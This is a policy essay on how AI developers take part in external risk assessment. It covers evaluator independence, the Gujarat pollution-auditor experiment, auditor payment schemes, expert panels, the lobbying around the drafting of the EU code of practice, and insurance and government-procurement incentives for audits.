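The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on September 18, soon after the companies made their pledges. More than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
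2. Each developer takes in several organisations with different views and expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms and speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators over unflattering results, and evaluators' funding would survive such results.
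5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect the data of customers and other outsiders.

Neither company meets all five conditions. Anthropic comes closer on access, although its exclusion of architecture and legal material goes beyond the exceptions in the letter, and its business with Accenture fits poorly with the first condition. OpenAI does better on the second condition because it signed four organisations at once. Transluce's access to the board committee also fits the third condition well, but the ban on it publishing results about internal models does not. The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them, which looks like an oversight given the dismissals at OpenAI.

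### Evaluators' ties to funders and companies

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the Forum itself. Many of its members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one Forum member's chief executive previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity in the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies.

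METR's own policy sets a good standard for judging this, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Gyges argues that METR's ties to Anthropic fail any such standard. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties, such as having lived with the people they were auditing, would normally have to step aside.

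The evidence for a conflict of interest is stronger than the evidence that it has changed any findings. METR told Anthropic that one report didn't support its conclusion and said publicly that another report understated a risk. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor who owns part of Anthropic would gain from a reassuring report, but a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone might prefer an alarming one. An evaluator who depends on both could err either way. Evidence against one kind of bias won't reassure readers who worry about the other.

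Shared background can also affect which questions evaluators think to ask. Members of one movement might all concentrate on models that escape control and overlook harm to ordinary users. The Forum's second condition would help only if developers also chose evaluators from outside the movement. Bak-Coleman accepts that some of the Forum's members, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, are exceptions.

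Better rules could deal with looser ties. The Forum's disclosure standard, AEF-1, includes a question on whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and notes that the journal *PNAS* asks about the previous four years. During the assessment of Anthropic, one METR team member was discussing a job there. METR could still answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks anyway, had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, and reported that the person declined the offer. METR did more than the standard required, which is a good argument for making the standard stricter. A one-year ban on accepting a job from an assessed company would address the incentive more directly, though it might deter some of the few people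 who can do this work.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Factory inspections in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, are unusually direct evidence of whether such incentives matter. The state required polluting plants to hire private firms to audit them. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

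Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its auditors. For the other, the researchers made several changes over two years:

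- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely a sham. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

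Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

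The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might do little without the repeat measurements, for instance. But the experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of paid and unpaid AI evaluators would be, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new system.

### Would a pooled fund work for AI?

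Under the pooled fund that Anthropic favours, several contributors would pay for evaluations, so no evaluator would depend on the company it was judging. The cost is manageable. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more. At that rate, auditing the accord's six signatories would start at about $6 million, less than a tenth of what METR alone has just raised. Continuous work at the higher levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost several times as much.

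Paying evaluators from a pooled fund, with no other changes, would copy only the least important part of the Gujarat reform. METR and Transluce already decline payment for their embedded work, but developers still chose them, limited the scope of their work and kept the right to redact. Pooled money would matter more for commercial firms such as Accenture and for small evaluators that can't afford to work unpaid.

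The fund would do more good if it also assigned the evaluators. Evaluators would then have less reason to be lenient in the hope of another invitation, because developers couldn't reward them with one. Gujarat could draw from many auditing firms that took similar measurements, but AI has few qualified evaluators, and an expert on viruses can't stand in for an expert on hacking. Still, a fund could choose at random from the two or three suitable teams for each subject, after excluding any with a conflict of interest. The developers that contribute to the fund would need to stay out of those decisions, or they would still be choosing their own evaluators indirectly.

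Two differences from Gujarat are harder to deal with. Auditors there could measure smoke with a standard instrument and compare it to a legal limit, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat's plants also had to let an auditor in, and a regulator could punish them for what the auditor found, but an AI developer can refuse the team the fund assigns or stop contributing after a bad report. A pooled fund could still make evaluators more honest, but the worst developers would have little reason to let them in or to change.

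Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Government money could replace contributions from developers, but a government that wanted favorable findings about its own country's companies would also be biased.

### How to reward a careful auditor

A fund also has to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models private regulators of AI and shows how paying auditors for each fault they find can fail. Developers in the model can adapt to the regulator they face, behaving safely when it is vigilant and cutting corners when it isn't.

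In a simple example, auditors earn a bounty for finding faults. Careful work costs them 4 and careless work costs nothing. Developers behave well when the auditor is careful, so a careful auditor finds no faults, earns no bounty and loses 4. A careless auditor misses the faults and breaks even. Auditors therefore do better by being careless, however large the bounty is.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend always rewarding auditors unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the auditor gets a fee of 10 and loses it if a recheck uncovers a missed fault:

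| Payment rule | Careful auditor earns | Careless auditor earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 10 for each fault found | −4 | 0 |
| Fee of 10; rechecks uncover every missed fault | 6 | 0 |
| Fee of 10; rechecks uncover half of missed faults | 6 | 5 |
| Fee of 10; rechecks uncover a quarter of missed faults | 6 | 7.5 |

In this example, careful work is more profitable for the evaluator only if rechecks uncover more than 40% of missed faults. Raising the fee to 20 would lower that threshold to 20%, so a fund can, within limits, pay more to make up for rechecks that catch fewer faults.

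If a developer behaves well whatever the auditor does, the reward doesn't penalise carelessness. A careless auditor has nothing to miss and keeps the fee, and nobody discovers the carelessness until the developer changes its behaviour. Gujarat's rechecks avoided this problem by testing the auditor's measurements, which could expose a made-up reading even at a clean plant. For AI, a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests or reread some of its transcripts. The errors in METR's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts suggest that even a conscientious evaluator would benefit. The second team would need the same access as the first, so the developer would have to let in two groups of outsiders instead of one.

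## Consultations, expert panels and voluntary reporting

Developers can also take part in risk assessment by answering questionnaires, joining expert panels, commenting on draft rules and asking the public what it wants. These activities cost far less than hosting evaluators, but it is harder to tell whether they achieve anything.

A developer's contribution depends on the kind of engagement. When it informs people, it contributes data, such as how often its safeguards fail. In a consultation, one side asks for the other's views and then decides alone. The developer contributes expertise when a regulator consults it, but little more than attention when it consults the public. When a developer shares a decision, outsiders can change the outcome, so the developer must be willing to change course.

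For example, a company that publishes a report on a finished model has informed people. If it asks nurses how the model should answer questions about overdoses, it has consulted them. If the nurses can delay the model's release until the answers are safe, they share the decision about when to release it.

*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a guide for development teams that grades participation, from consultation that resembles ordinary user research to long partnerships in which outsiders help decide what a product is for. The guide prompts teams to ask how their process will allow for disagreement. A company that can't answer that is probably only informing people.

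### Answering the OECD's questions

The G7 countries have a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, which advises mostly rich countries on policy, launched a questionnaire that lets organisations report how their practices compare with the code. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 responses, which cover topics such as risk management, transparency and safety research.

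OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to report by mid-April, according to *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025). All four did. When the OECD announced its analysis that September, it named them among the 20 participants, along with NTT, Salesforce and Fujitsu. Meta, Amazon and xAI were not named, but they could be among the other 13. Not all 20 participants were AI developers; some were telecommunications companies, advisory firms or educational institutions.

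The questionnaire's main advantage is that developers all answer the same questions in public. At the Paris AI summit, Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface complained that the safety frameworks companies had promised in Seoul were full of phrases like "we may decide". Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere suggested that policymakers would struggle to reconcile the frameworks, and liked the OECD's standard questions. If three developers state how many days they give outside testers and a fourth writes only that it believes in collaboration, readers will notice that the fourth gave no number.

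The organisations are describing themselves, and the OECD's announcement mentions no outside check on their answers. Its conclusion that leading developers are taking "significant steps" can't be more reliable than those answers. The OECD also found that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. That may be true, but larger firms also have more staff to fill in questionnaires, which could make their practices look more advanced. It would help a great deal if the OECD picked two answers at random from each organisation and asked for the supporting documents.

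### Few developers on the expert panels

Risk scanning relies on expert judgement, and many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that make them. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, approached 303 experts to ask which measures would reduce large-scale risks such as attacks on infrastructure or harm to elections. Of the 76 who answered, 7.9% worked in industry, which is six people. The researchers had tried to get more:

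| Field | Approached | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Other | 34 | 9 | 26% |

Nobody knows why industry experts were less than half as likely to reply. Their employers may discourage replying, or the experts may find the survey less interesting because they worry less about these risks than academics do.

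The Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025 included more people from companies than the 2024 survey did. Of the 227 panellists who named their type of employer, 39 (17%) worked for companies, but only nine (4%) worked for a frontier AI company. The two studies recruited differently, and the 2024 survey didn't separate AI developers from other firms, so the figures don't show that participation has risen.

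In the 2024 survey, between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Industry experts made up a smaller share of respondents than the researchers had aimed for. If seven industry experts who disagreed had replaced seven respondents who agreed, industry would have reached that share, and the lowest figure would have dropped to about 53%, still a majority.

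Employees of frontier developers could also have done little to change the result of the Delphi study. On average, its panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody introduced new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. About 120 panellists claimed expertise on that risk. Even if all nine frontier employees were among them, and each had answered zero instead of the average, the result would still have been about 20%.

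The studies lose information. Uuk and colleagues, for example, suspect that they missed practical knowledge about which measures are feasible. In their survey, 98% of experts considered third-party audits technically feasible, but the instructions told them to assume that companies would carry out every measure well and that a competent regulator would oversee it. Someone who has tried to give an outside auditor secure access to an unreleased model might have been able to say more about those assumptions.

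A Delphi study could benefit from including a well-informed employee of an AI developer, because a single well-informed comment can lead many participants to revise their answers between rounds. However, the employee may not be free to share what they know. A company can send several experts and still contribute very little if the useful evidence is confidential.

Companies review drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* but don't write them. Governments commissioned the report, a survey of the science, after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) lists 14 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 18, including OpenAI but no longer Zhipu. None of the 2026 edition's writers is listed as working for a developer, and they had full discretion over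 the text.

This is consultation in the strict sense, and it suits the purpose well, since companies can correct mistakes about their own models but can't insist on changes. But the acknowledgements don't list what each company asked for, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's reviewers added missing facts or objected to facts they didn't like.

### Asking the people affected

The Delphi panel judged that AI users and the general public are most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governance bodies such as regulators are most responsible for addressing them. This gives developers a good reason to consult the public, and a few have done so.

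In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3, but it did not adopt the public's full list for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' responses, compared their preferences with its rules of behaviour, and changed some rules where the two differed.

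By the companies' own accounts, public input has changed decisions about how a model should talk to people. Neither exercise let the public decide whether to release a model, how long outsiders should test it or how much risk is acceptable. The public's interests and the company's are most likely to conflict on these questions. The companies also chose what to ask and which answers to act on.

Government consultations have similar limits. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises 24 events held before the Bletchley Park meeting. Participants raised bias, jobs and disinformation, and some warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it is supposed to control. But the government had already published its objectives for the summit, which stayed focused on the most advanced models. The government didn't ask participants for evidence for their claims or try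 to establish whether they agreed.

One request that matched a later decision was for a shared assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risks. The countries at the summit agreed to support one, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The government may have already intended this, since it added in its summary that the UK would be well placed to lead such work. Without a record of what it planned before the events, nobody can tell whether the consultation influenced the decision. Developers could avoid this doubt about their own consultations by publishing their plans beforehand and listing what they changed afterwards.

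### Drafting Europe's code

Companies had a say in their own rules when the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting (Euronews, 2025), and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting in September 2024.

The head of the Commission's AI Office spoke of more than a thousand organisations participating. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest but the office approved nearly 400 organisations.

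Numbers on that scale are a poor measure of influence, because the participants didn't all have the same access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies this by saying the code was mainly addressed to them. The Commission scheduled the first workshop for October 23, before the first draft came out, and promised all participants high-level minutes, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them.

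Everyone else had working groups and crowded online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the European Commission was still planning a separate discussion with civil society groups. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said that when this workshop took place, organisers told the groups that only minor changes were possible.

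Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber them, but a developer with a large policy team and regular meetings with the chairs probably has more influence than a charity whose one employee on the subject submits written questions to a queue.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, relies partly on anonymous sources, but some of its evidence comes from documents. In lobby papers sent to governments, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Fortune (2025) describes a similar retreat on disinformation, which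 the first draft had clearly treated as a risk that companies must assess.

None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters said they downgraded fundamental rights because other businesses build products on a general-purpose model in ways its developer can't foresee, so those businesses should be responsible for any violations. The final code tried to reach a compromise.

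Opinions on who won also vary. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers had obtained "important concessions", while lawmakers had secured provisions on rights and copyright. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the drafting, told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that developers were the least happy of all the groups and civil society was "mildly happy". But companies have good reason to look unhappy while they are still deciding whether to sign.

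### The developer that attends everything and weakens the text

Attendance alone does not show whether a developer has contributed to the assessment of risk. If a developer goes to every meeting, comments on every draft and gets half of the requirements removed, whether it has contributed depends on how it got them removed.

Drafters can improve a text by weakening it. If a draft requires companies to measure a danger that nobody knows how to measure, a developer can show the drafters its own failed attempts, other experts can examine them, and the drafters can drop the requirement. The developer has then contributed expertise. If it simply threatens not to sign, the drafters learn what the company wants but nothing about the risk. This is lobbying, which is legal and common but shouldn't count as help with risk assessment.

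The harder cases are those in which a company makes a serious argument in private. The argument about discrimination is serious because a developer can't foresee every use of its model. Rights groups could have given a serious answer, that bias in the training data is already in the model before anyone builds on it. They could have done so at the meeting if they had been invited, or in writing if they had received the minutes. When a company's opponents can't hear its argument, the drafters can't know how well it would stand up to a reply.

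Engagement can also become a display in which people may speak but cannot affect the result. Civil society groups in the EU process feared that taking part gave it legitimacy. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they expected the code to be even weaker without them. Van der Geest's account of a workshop late in the process suggests that both choices were reasonable.

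Companies reply that rules written without them won't work. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from the tech-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, argued that the code could succeed only if it was clear, practical and proportionate. Bertuzzi adds that under the AI Act, developers were always meant to help write the code. The expert surveys offer some support for the companies' view, since a panel with six people from industry is a poor guide to what companies can do.

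The reply justifies hearing developers, but not hearing them separately or showing them drafts that others can't see. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, allege that leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting process. Nemitz is a former Commission official and the article is an opinion piece, but the objection is strong if the allegation is true.

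Using independent drafters isn't enough to protect a document from pressure either. Independent experts wrote both the EU code and the *International AI Safety Report*, yet the code came under far more pressure, probably because the report needs nobody's signature. Bertuzzi thinks the Commission badly wanted companies to sign the code to show that the AI Act wasn't holding back innovation, so refusing gave companies leverage. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final.

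Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have adopted the code without any signatures, possibly in a stricter version, because the AI Act binds the companies anyway. That would have removed most of the companies' leverage. The Commission might also have lost some goodwill from firms whose cooperation it needs to enforce the law, so officials' preference for negotiating is understandable.

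A more open drafting process would have been less of a burden on participants. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands hard to cope with. It recommends that the AI Office publish a report on the drafting, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies. For the next version of the code, the office could publish every written submission as it arrives, along with the drafters' reason for each major change. Had it done this for the current code, rights groups could have seen that Google and Microsoft had submitted the same sentence and responded to it before the third draft.

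## Commercial and practical rewards for taking part

Staying out of external assessment saves a developer money, time and embarrassment, so anyone who wants it to join has to offer something better. A reward works if it meets three conditions:

- The developer gets it only by taking part.
- It is worth more to the developer than taking part costs.
- A developer that only pretends to take part doesn't get it.

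Suppose an audit costs a developer $2 million in fees, staff time and delay, and a government contract open only to audited developers would earn it $5 million. The contract meets the first two conditions. It fails the third if officials accept any document with "audit" in the title, because a developer can get such a document for much less than $2 million.

Earlier programmes gave companies too little reason to take part. The EPA offered nanomaterial firms a mention on its website, which was worth less to them than the 150 hours of work required. The US cybersecurity service sent companies its warnings whether or not they shared any of their own.

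### How an insurer could reward an audit

An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it has a reason to find out how likely that is. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain how this could work for AI agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance, but the other authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurer QBE. In simplified form, the process has six steps:

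1. Insurers and technical experts agree on a standard, such as the safeguards that an agent handling payments must have.
2. An auditor checks the company against the standard.
3. Testers attack the agent and measure how often it fails.
4. The insurer uses the scores to estimate likely losses. It then adjusts the price for the company's safeguards, its industry and the chance that many customers will claim at once.
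5. Testers repeat the tests while the policy runs, because agents change within months.
6. After an incident, investigators work out what failed, and the insurer updates its prices and requirements.

The test scores stand in for the decades of claims that a car insurer can consult.

If a company pays $2 million a year for cover without an audit and $1.2 million with one, the audit saves it $800,000 a year. That would pay for a limited audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, but not for a moderate one at $1 million or more. The reward is much larger if unaudited companies can't get cover at all. AIUC insures only companies that pass an audit against its standard, AIUC-1, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report sponsored by Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers. AIUC offers these companies up to $50 million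 of cover, and outsiders retest them every quarter. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

Insurers are also fairly well placed to spot sham audits. If AIUC accepts one, it pays the resulting claims, whereas the certifiers in Responsible Care lost nothing when a certified plant kept polluting. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. Under a $50 million policy, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to demand expensive tests for the largest dangers.

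Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while keeping their security requirements shallow and enforcing them inconsistently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company, but argues that they can still refuse cover to companies without basic precautions. Cyber insurers, for instance, require customers to use a second check at login. This is easy to verify, unlike whether a model deceives its developer, so insurers will probably enforce simple security rules long before anything like a full audit.

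### What insurers cover in 2026

Most companies now get some AI cover without an audit. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. This "silent coverage" does not meet the first condition, because careful and careless companies both have it.

Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from standard US policies, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover merely because a lawsuit against it mentioned AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered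 for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked theirs.

How many AI risks insurers exclude depends on which policies one counts. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations where they could identify a position, 53% offered cover, 28% were unclear and 20% excluded the threat. But they relied on public material, including marketing, and 14 of the 26 entries were products that insurers had designed or extended for AI. In a table of 14 AI risks and eight ordinary types of business insurance, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Insurers do sell cover for AI risks, but increasingly as a separate product.

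An insurance exclusion that applies to every company gives companies a reason to get an audit only if the insurer sells the excluded cover back to those that pass.

Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI models. Developers buy much less cover than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A developer with a captive would mostly assess its own risks, although an outside insurer that took on a share of them could ask for an audit.

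Insurers might instead put pressure on developers through the developers' customers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. However, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. An insurer that follows this advice has much less reason to care whether the supplier was audited.

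### Why rare catastrophes are hard to price

The advice makes sense for insurers because a faulty model can harm thousands of their customers at once.

An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, would expect to pay $10 million that year. If the losses are unrelated, the total will hardly ever exceed $20 million, so an insurer that collects $12 million in premiums needs about $8 million more in reserve.

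If all 1,000 customers instead use the same model and lose money only if it fails, each still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which is more than 83 years of premiums. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, so a shared failure of this kind is realistic. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such combined losses.

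The insurer also doesn't know that the chance is 1%. If it is 0.1%, premiums need to average only $1 million a year before expenses, but if it is 5%, they need to average $50 million. Auditors can find a weak safeguard, but they can't work out how often a disaster will happen when there has never been one.

Secrecy makes it harder for insurers to assess AI models. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate such models and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A private audit report would be very valuable to insurers.

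Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would give them the same reason as nuclear utilities to check on one another. But the safest developer would pay for accidents at less careful companies and might prefer to stay out, unless the mutual used audits to charge risky members more.

### Government buyers

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has an AI contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the replacement model and testing by the buyer.

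A supplier can't easily cheat on those tests, because the agency tries the model it will use. But an agency that uses a model to summarise letters will mostly test summaries, so it learns little about whether the model could help a hacker, and nothing about the models the developer keeps for its own staff.

So far there is more evidence that suppliers influenced the GSA's AI clause than that the clause changed their behaviour. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to a draft in August, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI, as Will reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final version included changes that some industry groups had asked for, according to Robles in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026). Some of those changes may have improved the clause. The GSA issued it before formal rulemaking,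 as Will notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), so suppliers may get another chance to influence the terms.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, under which a government would insist on an audit by an accredited auditor, at a stated level of assurance, before buying AI for sensitive work such as health care or defence. This would meet all three conditions for any developer that wanted the contract badly enough. The government would also need to specify that the audit must cover the whole company, because otherwise a developer could have only the model it sells to the government audited.

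### Customers, investors and rankings

A developer that could prove its models were reliable might sell more to private customers. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions.

Reliability is only part of safety, and audits designed to please customers could leave out the dangers that worry the public most. A bank, for example, may pay to find out whether a model will invent account balances, but probably won't pay to find out whether the model could help someone make a virus.

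Customers also have little bargaining power. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from. A customer that can't negotiate over liability probably can't secure an audit either. Zava recommends private buyers copy the structure of the GSA's clause, but doesn't assume they have the GSA's bargaining power.

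Investors own part of the company, so they lose money if any of its models causes an expensive disaster. Brundage and colleagues note that investors are taking more interest in AI risks, and expect audits to make investors more confident. But investors also profit when a company releases a model before its rivals do. If an audit would delay a release by two months, and investors expect that delay to cost more than the accidents the audit would prevent, they will prefer to skip the audit.

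Public rankings of AI developers' safety put little burden on developers, but they mostly reward disclosure. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on safety, OpenAI described outside testing it already did. Marking companies down for silence can also reduce a ranking's influence, as happened with AI Lab Watch. Rankings would be harder to game if they gave points only for claims that an outsider had checked.

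### Help that only participants can get

A simpler reward is having assessors find a developer's mistakes before anyone else does. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK and US government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. A developer can't get this help without handing over the model, and if it hands over the wrong one, it learns nothing useful about the right one. This reward therefore meets the first and third conditions automatically.

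Governments can also offer expertise that is hard to buy. For example, they employ people who know classified details about nuclear weapons and can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous without telling the developer the correct answer. An intelligence agency may know that foreign hackers are trying to steal a developer's models. The developer would value a warning about this, and the agency could give a more useful one if it understood how the developer stored its models.

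This reward is harder to reserve for participants when a fault affects several developers. Suppose an institute is testing one company's model and discovers a trick that also gets past the safeguards of a rival, which has refused all testing. The institute should warn the rival, because keeping quiet would preserve the advantage of taking part but leave the public exposed. It could still reserve more labour-intensive help, such as working on a repair and testing it again, for developers that give it access. The rival would then get some benefit without taking part, but much less than a participant.

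### Do audits pay for themselves?

Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous audits bring a developer concrete benefits. Some have already appeared, while others are predictions:

| Benefit | What has happened | What is still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found early | Government testers found problems that developers fixed before release | The repairs saved developers more than the testing cost |
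| Better internal testing | Developers have said that outside review strengthened their own evaluations | Developers will invest in safety earlier if they expect an audit |
| More sales | Businesses say that worries about errors slow their use of AI | Customers will choose an audited developer over an unaudited one |
| Cheaper insurance | AIUC sells cover to companies that pass its audit | Insurers will reward developers for audits of their most advanced models |
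| A stronger position in court | California has used OpenAI's own policies and admissions against it | Courts will treat an audit as evidence of care |

The last prediction could be wrong, since an audit also creates a record of every fault it finds. The paper's many authors include evaluators and AIUC staff, who would gain if developers bought more audits. But they openly doubt that market pressure alone will be enough in an industry where profits may be years away, and they warn that careful developers could fall behind if they alone pay for audits.

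Whether an audit pays for itself depends on how much of the harm from an accident the developer would bear. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cost society $500 million, the audit is worth $5 million to society. If the developer would bear only $50 million of that cost, the audit is worth $500,000 to the developer, who would lose money on it despite the large benefit to the public.

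### Rewards for developers that were already careful

A reward may just go to developers that would have behaved well anyway. The contract in the earlier example earns a developer $5 million and requires a $2 million audit. A careful developer passes and gains $3 million. A careless one would first have to spend $10 million on better safeguards and would lose $7 million overall, so it doesn't apply. The government has then paid to audit only the careful developer, which it had less reason to worry about.

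Making the audit easier would only replace this problem with the one in Responsible Care, where a badge that was easy to get may have attracted companies with something to hide.

The objection is largely right, but careful developers gain more than it implies. Anthropic and OpenAI both volunteered to let outsiders attack their monitoring systems, and both companies' systems turned out to have weaknesses. The reward also offsets some of the sales a careful developer loses while waiting for an audit, which reduces the pressure to copy a careless rival.

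Offering rewards in steps could motivate more of the careless developers. An insurer might take $3 million off the premium for a repair that costs $1 million, then offer further discounts for harder repairs. A developer that would never spend $10 million at once might still make the first repair, and the insurer would have a reason to check that it was done.

Increasing commercial rewards doesn't help if the developer has no use for them. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't focus on selling to businesses or even on releasing products. Such a company has few customers to lose and no government contract to win. If its investors are also patient, outsiders can offer it only help with finding its mistakes.

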